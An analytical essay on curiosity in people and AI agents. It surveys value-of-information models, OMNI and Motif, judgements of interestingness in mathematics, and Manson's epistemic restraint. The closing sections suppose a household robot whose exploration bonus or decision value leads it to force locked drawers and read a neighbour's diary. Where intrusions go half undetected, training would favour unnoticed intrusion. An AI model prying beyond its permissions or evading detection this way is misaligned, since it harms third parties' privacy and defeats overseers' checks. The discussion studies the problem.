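If the value of information explained human curiosity, people would be more curious about things they expected to need. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, built a model of this kind. The value of what someone knows is the sum, over everything they might meet, of the chance of meeting it again (p) times the chance that they would respond to it correctly. Curiosity about a thing is roughly how fast that value would rise with another look:

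curiosity ≈ γ · p · e^(−γh)

Here h is the number of times you have already encountered something, and γ is how quickly you learn about it. With γ at 1, something new that you have a 10% chance of encountering again scores 0.10. Something you have encountered three times and have a 90% chance of encountering again scores only 0.045, because you already know most of it.

Under the model, what people should be most curious about depends on their surroundings. If the things you have met often are the ones you will meet again, curiosity should be highest for things you half know, since you will rarely need the unfamiliar ones. If anything may turn up next, it should be highest for the things you know least about. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco who would normally be more curious about the local weather than about Kakamega's, until they got a job in Kakamega.

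They tested the prediction on 253 people, after excluding 49 who had revealed none or all of the answers. Participants rated their curiosity about 40 trivia questions and their confidence that they knew the answers. They could then reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds, and afterwards they took a quiz on ten of the questions, which paid 8 cents for each correct answer. Before choosing which answers to reveal, some people learned that the quiz would favour questions they felt confident about, and others that it would draw questions at random. The first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of, and the second mostly revealed those they were least sure of, as the model predicts.

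In a second experiment, 209 people had 30 guesses to practise three games, which involved finding sequences of one, three or six key presses. They could then win 25 cents by solving one of the games. People spent about 9 guesses on the hardest game when all three were equally likely to come up, and about 16 when it had an 80% chance of coming up.

These experiments show that people look for information they expect to need. It is less clear that they show curiosity, because participants had money at stake and people can want an answer without being curious. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately count any search for information as curiosity, whatever its motive. Their model also measures importance only by how often something will come up, because they assume that every correct response earns the same reward. A carpet the robot crosses daily could therefore outrank a test its owner has once a year,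 though they say the model could be extended to unequal rewards.

Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022), in *If it's important, then I'm curious*, come closer to measuring curiosity itself, because their participants stood to gain nothing from the answers. They first asked 300 people to rate popular science questions from Reddit on scales from 1 to 7. Each extra point of usefulness, whether to oneself or to society, was associated with 0.16 more points of curiosity. These effects are modest, since moving from one end of either usefulness scale to the other would add about one point of curiosity.

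They then varied how useful a topic seemed in an experiment with 240 people. Each participant read one article saying that research on fruit flies or rats could greatly benefit medicine, and one casting doubt on any benefit from research on the other animal. Curiosity rose by 1.04 points after the favourable article and by 0.44 after the unfavourable one. When participants could see five more facts about the two animals, they chose about three on the animal presented as useful and two on the other. But the favourable article also made people feel they understood the topic better, and the unfavourable one may have suggested that there was little to learn.

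A third experiment, with 203 people, addressed these problems by comparing three articles on fruit flies. One gave interesting facts about how they reproduce, another described their importance to the environment, and the third their importance to medical research. Understanding rose by similar amounts in all three groups, but curiosity rose most after the medical article. The increase after the interesting facts was too small to distinguish from chance. Dubey and colleagues conclude that interesting facts alone are not enough to raise curiosity. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one article read by about 67 people, and the environmental article didn't raise curiosity significantly more than the interesting facts did.

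None of the participants could use what they learned about fruit flies, so it had almost no value for their own decisions. Hume's example of a stranger inspecting a city's walls seems to fit this case better, since the stranger enjoys the walls' usefulness without needing their protection. People's curiosity seems to respond to importance in general, not only to whether they can act on an answer.

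People also seek both less and more information than the calculation justifies. A free observation can't have a negative value, because you can always ignore it, but many people avoid learning their HIV status even when the test is free. People also watch detective shows to find out who committed a fictional murder. Dubey and Griffiths call these shows "the donuts of curiosity", since they have the signs of important information but aren't important. Celebrity gossip may be absorbing for the same reason.

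### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation requires someone to specify how good or bad each outcome is. Information-directed sampling assumes that the agent knows the reward for each outcome, and Arumugam and Van Roy assume the same. The result in the medical example depends mostly on the 100 and the 20. If the designer had entered 15 instead of 100, the robot would have had no reason to look at the test. Whoever chooses the numbers decides what matters. Here they reflect the owner's interests, and unless someone adds the neighbour's, the agent will treat a useful diary like any other useful source.

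The calculation also gives no weight to knowledge that nobody will act on. By this measure, the answer to Hamish's question about whether Ben Nevis is growing is worth nothing to him unless it would affect a decision he has to make. By Ross's standard, a robot that values information only for decisions lacks the virtue of curiosity, like the geologist who wants a job with an oil company. If the designer removed its reward, the robot would value every observation at zero and stop inquiring, whereas a virtuous inquirer would continue.

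The method accounts better for some of what people admire in disinterested inquiry. Information gain assigned one bit to a coin toss and one bit to discovering which of two laws governs falling bodies. If the law bears on fifty later decisions and improves each by 0.2 points, learning it is worth 10 points, while the coin toss, which bears on no decision, is worth nothing. Discoveries with what Ross calls fertility therefore rank high, as long as somebody will use the results. But so do Grimm's awkward cases, the location of your next meal and the telephone directory that a maniac wants you to memorize.

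If a designer gave the agent points for knowledge itself, with the same number for every piece, trivial facts about the carpet would again earn points. To give some pieces more, the designer would already need to know which truths are significant.

Most knowledge pays off in decisions that the learner can't yet foresee. The natural extension is to average over tasks that the agent might face:

value = Σ P(task) · (value of the information for that task)

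This makes some undirected looking worthwhile. Suppose the carpet has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving off a poisonous dye that would lose the owner 5,000 points, that looking would reveal the dye, and that removing the carpet would deduct 20 points. Looking is then worth about 5 points, even though it will almost certainly reveal nothing useful. Cases like this could support Schmitt and Lahroodi's defence of curiosity that ignores our interests. But the robot will look only if its list of possible tasks includes dealing with poisonous carpets.

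The ranking therefore depends on the probabilities of the tasks. If the robot assumes that everything is equally likely to matter, it ranks things by information gain again. Suppose it expects a quiz on everything it could have looked at, and its score for each question is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Before it looks at the carpet, it gives the right pattern a probability of 1/16, which scores −4. Afterwards it scores 0, so looking is worth 4 points. Likewise, the diary is worth 3 points and the medical test 0.469, the same as their information gains in bits. So information gain is a value of information for an agent that expects a quiz on everything with equal stakes. Similarly, in Dubey and Griffiths's model, when everything is equally likely to come up and equally easy to learn, curiosity depends only on how little one knows.

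The owner of a robot that works in one flat could list its likely tasks and roughly how often they come up. Nobody could write such a list for an agent meant to do basic research, or to go on learning for years, because the uses of a discovery often appear long after it is made. Anyone who guesses which discoveries will be useful is already judging their significance.

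## Interestingness judged by models trained on human writing

A designer who can't list the uses of an agent's future discoveries could rely on other people's guesses. People have written a great deal about what they find fascinating, useful or dull, and a language model trained on that writing can imitate their judgements. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed using a foundation model (a model trained on vast amounts of human-made data, such as GPT-4) as a "model of interestingness" that helps choose what an agent practises next.

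### Filtering out learnable trivia

OMNI trains an agent on many tasks and starts from learning progress, which ignores tasks that are impossible or already mastered. Zhang and colleagues point out that this still leaves endless trivia. An agent could rearrange silverware forever, getting better at each slightly new arrangement. They therefore add a second filter:

1. They test the agent regularly and keep two running averages of its success on each task, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind.
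2. The gap between the averages is the learning progress. It counts whether the agent is improving or forgetting, and they adjust it for how often random actions succeed.
3. They give the foundation model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, and a list of candidates, and ask which candidates people would find interesting.
4. They multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draw the next tasks at random in proportion to the weights.

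Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. The agent would spend about 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks without the last two steps, and about 99.4% with them.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The 15 interesting tasks came from the original game and included collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The 90 boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In a second environment, BabyAI, the agent followed up to five instructions in a row, such as "go to a red ball", which made 1,364 possible tasks. The researchers ran each method ten times for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

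| Method of choosing tasks | Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting Crafter tasks | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| Learning progress and model of interestingness | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

The gap between the last two rows directly measures how much learnable trivia held the agent back. Oddly, the agent with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46. This is presumably because the boring tasks repeated the interesting ones, and an agent that reliably collects one piece of wood can go on to collect six.

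Zhang and colleagues then replaced the foundation model with an "oracle" that was given their own labels of which tasks were interesting. The results were almost the same, so the foundation model made few mistakes that affected the results. Its filter also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of two interesting tasks or reworded versions of one, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood".

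That is an impressive result about redundancy. But Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean, roughly, worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and their experiment mostly tests novelty. Every boring task in Crafter was a near copy of a good one, and the game's designers had already supplied the good ones, so a filter that could only recognize near copies might have done about as well. The researchers also put examples of choosing interesting tasks in the prompt, so some of the judgement may have been theirs. To test for worth, they would have needed tasks that were new, learnable and pointless, like memorizing the pattern of a carpet.

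Their third experiment had no fixed list of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 was told what the agent could and couldn't do, suggested new tasks, and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato, it suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. After a million steps the agent had learned 13 tasks to a success rate of 60%, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress and none when they were chosen at random. But those two methods chose from randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4 can judge difficulty than that it can judge what is worth doing.

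Even so, this design could take importance into account, which no ordinary novelty bonus can. A foundation model directing the household robot would presumably choose the medical test over the carpet, because people write about illness as if it matters. If the coin and the note about the town's water swapped importance, and somebody told the model, it would probably switch from the note to the coin, even though the designer never assigned a value to either.

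### Suggestions, environments and rewards

OMNI's successor, OMNI-EPIC, uses a foundation model to write the code for new environments, so the tasks are no longer limited by what a designer put in the environment. In 2023, Yuqing Du and colleagues had a language model suggest goals that suited the agent's current situation, and rewarded the agent for reaching them. Zhang and colleagues say that OMNI differs by taking the agent's past successes into account.

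Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues also published in 2023, uses a language model's judgements to create the reward itself. The model compares short descriptions of events in the dungeon game NetHack and picks one from each pair. The researchers train a reward function on those choices, and the agent receives that reward as it plays, much as it would a novelty bonus. In OMNI, the foundation model only affects which task the agent is rewarded for completing. Motif rewards the agent for reaching situations that resemble those the language model picked, so training pushes it towards any situation that scores well, including one that scores well by mistake.

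### Novel and learnable for whom

All these methods assume a human point of view. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things, called artifacts, that are both novel and learnable for that observer. The observer has a statistical model of the artifacts, and ℓ(t, T) is the model's error in predicting the artifact at a later time T after seeing every artifact up to time t. E is an average over chance.

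Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In an open-ended system, if the observer stops learning at any point, a less predictable artifact will always appear later. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given one. A machine that keeps designing new aircraft might be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien that knows so much about aircraft that no design is new to it.

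This definition excludes both versions of the noisy TV. Static is learnable but stops being novel once the observer knows the odds. A television that jumps to arbitrary channels stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't exclude trivia. They say that interestingness enters through the choice of ℓ, the observer's measure of error, because the interesting parts of an artifact are whichever features the observer decides to learn about. If ℓ measures error in predicting weaving patterns, an endless series of increasingly intricate carpets could count as open-ended, provided that studying earlier carpets helped the observer predict later ones. The man who writes down number plates fails the test, since no plate helps him predict the next. But a gossip might pass, because knowing the neighbours'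 history helps in predicting their quarrels, and those quarrels may keep getting stranger.

Like Goldman's theory of curiosity, the definition describes what somebody cares about but gives no basis for judging them wrong to care about it. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ before knowing anything about the system, which stops people from choosing a standard to flatter the output, but a trivial standard chosen in advance would satisfy that rule. They say humans are the most important observers for AI research because the aim is to produce things valuable to individuals and society. Such value is a further requirement that novelty and learnability don't guarantee.

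### Judging theorems

Mathematics is a better place than a video game to test how well a model judges interestingness, because mathematicians leave records of which results they single out. It also has an unlimited supply of trivial truths, since a machine could list correct theorems forever.

Earlier programs that invented mathematics relied on hand-written measures of interest. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents EvoAbstract, a method that learns these measures instead, using a language model to devise ways of scoring how valuable a mathematical object is within the theory built so far. In elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields, programs using the learned measures were significantly better at discovering concepts than programs using hand-written ones. However, Gangloff points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026)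 that the method learns from its own exploration and not from what people select. A measure that helps a program produce many concepts might therefore still favour concepts nobody wants.

Gangloff directly compared a language model's judgments with those of mathematicians. He used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, and collected three kinds of evidence about what mathematicians value: the 3,205 theorems that contributors list as the main results of their files, the theorems on curated lists such as one of 100 famous theorems, and 1,684 theorems that people refer to by name. He asked the model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. For comparison, he fitted a formula to features a program can measure, such as the length of the statement and the number of steps between the theorem and its most basic foundations.

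Each score below is the chance that, given two theorems from the same subfield, one of which people singled out, a method ranks that one higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Language model, seeing only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Measured features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
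| Measured features and language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

When the language model was also given the proofs, it tied with the measured features on main results and named theorems, and beat them by 4.5 points on curated lists. Gangloff's explanation is that the model has learned which landmark theorems people teach and survey, and no feature of the theorem itself contains that information. The model isn't just recalling papers, though, because when he also tested it on which results authors choose to state in their introductions, it did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

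Gangloff found much more agreement than one might expect. A single set of weights on the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each kind of evidence. Fitting separate weights to fields such as algebra and probability didn't help, though individual authors had small, stable differences in taste. He doesn't call this agreement objectivity, because people in one culture may have learned to value the same things. The shared weights carried over to some, but not all, of the selections in two other libraries of formal proofs.

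In his data, the shared weights were also more likely to single out theorems that were new compared with earlier ones in the library, but less likely to single out theorems whose statements were surprising under a general language model. A bonus for that kind of surprise would have steered an agent away from what mathematicians value.

The language model did badly in two harder cases. On definitions rather than theorems, it scored 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Gangloff also had another language model write duller versions of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases or weaker claims. With the trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the original first in only 45% of the groups, compared with 26% expected from guessing. So the judge could usually tell a landmark from an ordinary lemma, but in most groups it ranked some duller variant above the original.

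These figures have limitations. Mathematicians may list a theorem because it is useful for teaching, and the two language models that Gangloff used as judges date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and mathematicians had to judge the importance of many results at once. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of three hours of computing each.

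*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes some experts who had no doubt that the best results were important. One result is a claimed proof related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof would rule out zeros in a whole strip where the full hypothesis allows none. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a human who did this would get a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, "no questions asked". Steven Strogatz picked out a theoretical limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large grids of numbers. That number grows as a power of the grid's width, and the best known exponent, previously about 2.37, is now at most 2.25 if the proof is right.

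These judgements are about problems that people chose. Mathematicians had been working on many of them for decades, so the model didn't need to decide what was worth asking. The agents that explored Atari games were in a somewhat similar position, because the games' designers had already put new things where players needed to go. A remark by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, which The Washington Post (2026) reported in June, suggests that choosing the problems would have been the harder part. He said that the models' weakness was understanding "Why it is that we're doing what we're doing?", and that they had no broader agendas.

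The critics disputed where the value of a solution lies, but did not call the problems trivial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter after OpenAI announced an earlier result in September. They warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, makes a similar point in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). She says people pose problems less because the answers will be practical and important than because the problems are "interesting journeys", and that the models "just skip to the end".

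This fits Ross's idea that some inquiries are more fertile than others. If a question is worth asking partly because of the tools people will invent while answering it, an answer without the tools has only some of that value. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a good example, one of OpenAI's earlier proofs in his own field. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach, what else it could prove, or what it showed about quantum information.

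But an answer can lead to further results even when its proof is opaque. The result on the Riemann hypothesis would give much better estimates of how many primes there are below a given number, and those estimates would be just as useful if nobody enjoyed working towards the proof. The letter's objection is strongest for problems that people valued mainly as training. For the others, mathematicians will need more than the few weeks they have had to see what they can build on the results.

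One of OpenAI's later claims shows why a model that judges interestingness needs a specified audience. On October 26, the company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that this framework, which underlies modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) notes that many physicists find the question of little relevance because the theory's predictions already match the data. A model trained only on physicists' writing would rank the result low, while one trained only on mathematicians' writing would rank it very high, and both rankings would accurately reflect their sources.

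### Interesting to write about, or important

The topics people write about most aren't the most important ones. Plutarch's visitors to Rome walked past the statues to stare at deformed slaves, and a model trained on their letters home would have learned that the slave market was more interesting than the statues. The October manuscripts are a modern example. thezvi complains that what some mathematicians considered the biggest day in mathematical history wasn't front-page news, and he thinks editors either didn't understand it or assumed that readers wouldn't care. A model that learned importance from the amount of coverage would have missed it.

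The best reply is that a language model doesn't have to judge importance by the amount of coverage. Human writing also includes textbooks, obituaries, reviews and complaints that the news is trivial, so a model can learn what people think on reflection as well as what they click on. Some informal evidence comes from thezvi, who reports that when people described the October results to language models as a hypothetical, the models replied that such results would be historic and belonged on the front page, a judgment closer to the mathematicians' than the editors' was.

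If this reply is right, the wording of the question matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues asked what people would find interesting, while Gangloff asked what working mathematicians would consider significant. For the household robot, the first question might well favour the neighbour's diary over the owner's test result, while asking what matters most to the owner would probably favour the test. Grimm's example of where your next meal is coming from is the opposite of the diary, because it is important without being interesting. None of the experiments above made a model choose between something fascinating but useless and something dull but important, so we can only guess how well the wording works.

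A model's judgments of interestingness can also become unreliable once another system is trained to satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen with any such model. If someone trained a program to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, they say, the model might eventually stop being a good guide. Their own experiments mostly avoid the problem because the agent isn't rewarded for getting a favorable judgment from the foundation model. Motif is more exposed, and so is any system that generates theorems and keeps the ones a judge rates highly. Gangloff's judge already chose a duller variant in more than half the groups, even though nobody had trained the variants to fool it.

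Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting new human judgements as often as necessary and retraining the model on them. That should help, though people can be fooled too, and a fast generator will produce more than they can read. Gangloff recommends using several signals together, which makes the judge harder to fool by accident. This protects less against deliberate optimization, since a program could easily make its proofs longer relative to their statements.

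Things that nobody finds interesting yet are harder to judge. A model trained on human writing has learned from people who had already made up their minds, and Gangloff's judge was strongest on the canon, where opinion was most settled. An unexpected truth may also look like a mistake. When a writer for Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". It may turn out to be right, but a judge that dismisses whatever is far from the existing literature would be bad at recognizing the discoveries that change it.

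Two models' rankings also differed widely on how much the release mattered. Will Depue asked GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to rank all the discoveries of the previous three years. In the results thezvi quotes, the share from that day's release was 81% for GPT-6 Pro and 59% in Fable 5.1's top 100. Without an expert ranking to compare them with, we can't tell which list is better.

Gangloff's work on definitions suggests that a judge can't be expected to tell from a new definition's form whether it will be useful. He found that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. The number of later results that used a definition predicted whether people would single it out (67.7%) much better than the language model did, and nothing he measured about a new definition's form predicted its use. He advises that an exploring program keep new definitions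 provisionally and judge them by what they lead to.

A program guided by such a judge should also spend some effort on things the judge rates as uninteresting, which is much of what Schmitt and Lahroodi admire in human curiosity. OMNI does a little of this, since it reduces the weight of boring tasks without removing them. That was enough in Crafter, where the boring tasks really were boring. A program doing research would need to spend a larger share of its effort this way. How much larger depends on how often its judge is wrong about new ideas, which it can only find out by pursuing some of the ideas the judge rates poorly.

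## Private information and the virtue of restraint

An agent could judge perfectly how much each piece of information matters and still be wrong to collect some of it. It would lack what Neil Manson calls epistemic restraint, the virtue of not seeking knowledge when seeking it would be wrong or wasteful. His *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* argues that recent philosophers have mostly studied traits that help people gain knowledge, and have praised restraint only when it serves the same end. Lorraine Code's "epistemic prudence", for example, is a sense of which inquiries are likely to prove impossible, and it helps people learn more by choosing better inquiries. Manson wants to explain why people should sometimes leave a question alone even when they could easily answer it.

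### How an inquiry can go wrong

Manson separates the content of an inquiry, what someone wants to find out, from the process of finding it out. Suppose Tom swallows a substance to learn whether it is poisonous and becomes very ill. The process harmed him, not the knowledge. He could have learned the same thing from a reference book, and swallowing the substance by accident would have made him just as ill. Similarly, if Tom glances at a car crash as he drives past and sees a dead child's face, the sight may haunt him for days, though reading about the death in the evening paper would not.

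Seeking knowledge can also harm other people. During the Second World War, scientists in Unit 731 of the Japanese army tested anthrax and plague on Chinese civilians to develop them as weapons. The Americans who captured the scientists thought the results so valuable that they granted them clemency in exchange. The knowledge may have been valuable, but that does nothing to excuse how the scientists got it.

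An inquiry can have a harmless process and a bad purpose. Brad and Tina both want to know whether a certain substance causes pain. Neither experiments on people, and their laboratory work is indistinguishable. Tina hopes to use the substance against bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Brad works for a brutal security service and wants a method of torture that leaves no evidence.

Manson also considers what an inquiry takes time away from. In another example, Tom wants to spend his spare time raising money for a children's hospital in Malawi, but he spends most of it on social networks finding out what his friends are doing, and never raises the money. His fault lies in how he spends his time rather than in what he reads. He may be bad at dividing up his time, or he may know that the hospital matters more and lack the willpower to act on it.

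Finally, social context matters. Manson's invented character Vicious Tony goes to a little girl's funeral and asks her distraught father, an expert on porcelain, how much his Meissen figurine is worth. At a restaurant, he loudly asks a friend how her trial for theft went. At the theatre, he misses most of the play because he keeps phoning the babysitter and checking her answers against a hidden camera. The price of a figurine is no secret, and a parent has good reason to care what the babysitter is doing, but Tony lacks compassion when he asks his question at the funeral and trust when he keeps calling from the theatre. Manson thinks people need to trust each other to live well, and that trusting someone means not always checking on them.

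### Tom and Jerry

Manson doubts that most subjects are off limits in themselves. He makes an exception for facts about individual people, such as their medical history, political views, religion, sexual orientation and close relationships. He borrows his reasons from defenders of privacy. Charles Fried argued that people need privacy to become capable of intimacy, trust and friendship, and James Rachels added that breaches of privacy can embarrass people or harm them in other ways.

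Manson then imagines six ways in which Tom might try to learn, or happen to learn, that his neighbour Jerry has cancer.

| What Tom does | Does he learn of the cancer? | Does he enter Jerry's house? | Manson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in and reads Jerry's diary | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Stands in his own yard to overhear Jerry's phone call through an open window | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Tries to read Jerry's emails from his loft, and fails | No | No | Wrong |
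| Sees Jerry leave a cancer ward in distress while visiting a relative, and works it out | Yes | No | Innocent |
| Hears it from a gossipy neighbour without asking | Yes | No | Innocent |
| As a police officer investigating a murder, breaks in after Jerry has disappeared and reads his diary for clues | Yes | Yes | Arguably justified |

In the first three cases, Tom does wrong because he tries, without a good enough reason, to find out something that Jerry has an interest in keeping to himself. Neither learning the fact nor entering the house explains these verdicts. In the loft, Tom does wrong without learning anything, and at the hospital, he learns what he would have found in the diary and does nothing wrong.

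A novelty bonus can't make this distinction. If Tom thought there was a one-in-eight chance that Jerry had cancer, finding out gives him 3 bits of information whether he reads it in the diary, overhears it, works it out at the hospital or hears it from the neighbour. He learns nothing in the loft, so the bonus there would be zero, which marks the attempt as a waste of time but not as a wrong.

In the hospital case, Tom is innocent because he had come to visit a relative. If he went back the next day to see whether Jerry had another appointment, he would be prying, even though he would still be in a public corridor. Someone rewarded for reducing their uncertainty would have a reason to go back.

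In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. If Jerry's doctor tells a specialist about the cancer, that fits the reason Jerry told the doctor, but telling Jerry's employer doesn't. By this standard, the gossipy neighbour is probably at fault for repeating the news, and Tom would be too if he repeated it. Manson's virtue concerns what people try to find out, while Nissenbaum's theory also covers what they pass on. An AI agent that never discloses a secret might still go looking for secrets, so a test of disclosure alone wouldn't measure its restraint.

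### When the fault is a lack of curiosity

Restraint can also go too far. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies argue that curiosity about other people can be a moral virtue as well as an intellectual one, and that it is sometimes right to blame people for lacking it.

One example is a meeting between a patient and a mental health practitioner. In one study, patients with psychosis tried to talk about their symptoms, and their doctors hesitated and avoided answering. Patients often describe this as a lack of curiosity, and they would disclose more useful information if they thought the practitioner wanted to hear it. A curious practitioner doesn't have to agree with the patient, and can challenge a belief directly or offer another explanation. It matters that the practitioner treats the patient as a person with a valuable perspective and not just as a problem to solve.

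They also discuss people whose views are so far apart that argument fails. Claire denies that humans are changing the climate and thinks climate scientists are corrupt, so she doesn't count their data as evidence. An opponent who asks how she came to her view may learn that it was a response to some difficulty they have both faced. Claire may not change her mind, but the opponent is less likely to dismiss her as irrational.

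Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies doubt that curiosity itself is ever a vice. Someone who learns about another person's outlook to ridicule it is malevolent, and their curiosity merely serves that malevolence. Others just have poor judgement. The question "Where are you from?" can be friendly or alienating, depending on whether the person asked is a stranger, whether they are likely to want to talk about it and how often they hear it. Someone who asks it clumsily may only need practice, like a child who is overbearing because they are keen to help. Insensitivity suggests a worse fault only if it lasts.

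This is a generous view of nosy people, and it fits some of them badly. John, who opens his neighbours' mail in Kotsonis's example, isn't malevolent, and he doesn't need more practice. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies could say that his judgement is so bad that it is a vice, but then it matters little to the neighbours whether we call that vice curiosity or something else.

Their view conflicts with Manson's less than it might seem. The patient has come to the doctor and wants to be asked, unlike the people in Plutarch's story of the uninvited physician. Claire can decide how much of her story to tell. In both cases, the curious person asks someone who is free to keep quiet, while Tom tries to learn about Jerry without Jerry's knowledge. Their examples do show that an agent can't become virtuous just by avoiding personal information. For example, a household robot that never asked its owner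 how he felt would respect his privacy but care for him poorly.

### Whether a bonus rewards opening what is closed

Novelty bonuses might do worse than ignore the difference between asking and prying. There is a simple argument that they favour prying:

1. People keep private things closed, locked or out of sight.
2. So an agent rarely sees them.
3. A novelty bonus is high for things that the agent has rarely seen.
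4. So the bonus rewards the agent for opening what people keep closed.

The first premise is true of diaries and bank statements, but people leave plenty of private information in the open, as Jerry does when he talks by the window. They also close things that aren't private, such as cupboards full of plates. The second premise holds as long as locks and doors work. But if they work perfectly, the agent never gets in and never earns the bonus, so the argument applies only to things the agent could open with some effort.

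The third premise holds for bonuses that count visits, but closed things have no advantage over open things that are equally new. A diary the robot has never read and a carpet it has never seen both earn β. The diary gains an advantage as the open things become familiar. Suppose the diary is in a locked drawer, and the time and effort of opening the drawer reduce the value of a first look to half of β. A fourth look at any open thing in the flat is also worth half of β, and a fifth is worth only 0.45β. So once the robot has looked at everything else four times, it does better to open the drawer. The lock only delays the robot, and the more thoroughly the robot has explored, the more attractive the remaining closed places become.

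An information-gain bonus depends less on how rarely the robot has seen something than on how uncertain it is about the contents. A locked drawer earns nothing if the robot is sure it is empty. But things left in the open lose their value faster, because one look at the carpet takes its value from 4 bits to zero. If the neighbour writes a diary entry every evening, and each has 8 equally likely contents, a week of reading earns 21 bits, compared with 4 from the carpet.

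The argument is weaker for other bonuses. A pseudo-count bonus may give very little for the thirtieth drawer if the other 29 looked much the same. A robot using Pathak and colleagues' filter might be rewarded for opening drawers, since that changes the scene, but not for reading the writing inside. It would then intrude without learning anything, as Tom did in the loft.

The conclusion therefore holds only when an agent has exhausted the open things and can force the closed ones. A novelty bonus will then often reward it for opening them. In a building that keeps supplying new carpets, the agent may never get to the diary. The bonus rewards opening a cupboard of plates for the same reason, so it doesn't favour private things as such.

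Some experiments come close to this situation. Burda and colleagues' agent kept going back to dangerous places that were hard to reach, and the agent that played Super Mario Bros. found secret rooms. These results support the premise that bonuses draw agents to places that are hard to get into. But nobody has a right to keep those rooms private, so the results don't show an agent violating anyone's privacy. A better test would give an agent two drawers with equally uncertain contents, mark one private, and see whether it opened both equally often. Cases in 2026 of AI agents entering computer systems without permission would support the argument only if someone could trace them to a novelty bonus.

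### When the diary is worth more than the test

An agent that weighs information by its value for decisions won't open drawers out of boredom, but it may still open the wrong one. The medical test was worth 8 points to the robot's owner. Suppose the owner also wants to buy the neighbour's flat, and her diary would reveal the lowest price she would accept, which is worth 9 points to him. The agent would then choose the diary over the test. The diary really is more useful to the owner, so the agent hasn't misjudged its significance. A designer could correct for this in at least three ways.

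The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty for intrusion from the value of whatever the agent would learn. A penalty that is too low only changes the order in which the robot reads things. With a penalty of 5, the diary's value falls from 9 points to 4, while the test is worth 8, so the robot reads the test and then the diary. A penalty of 12 makes the diary's value negative, and the robot leaves it alone. But if the flat is a bargain and the diary is worth 20, the robot will accept the penalty and read it. The penalty also depends on detection. If the designer can catch only half of the intrusions, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 6, and the robot again gains by reading a diary worth 9. Training would then favour whatever kinds of intrusion the designer fails to notice.

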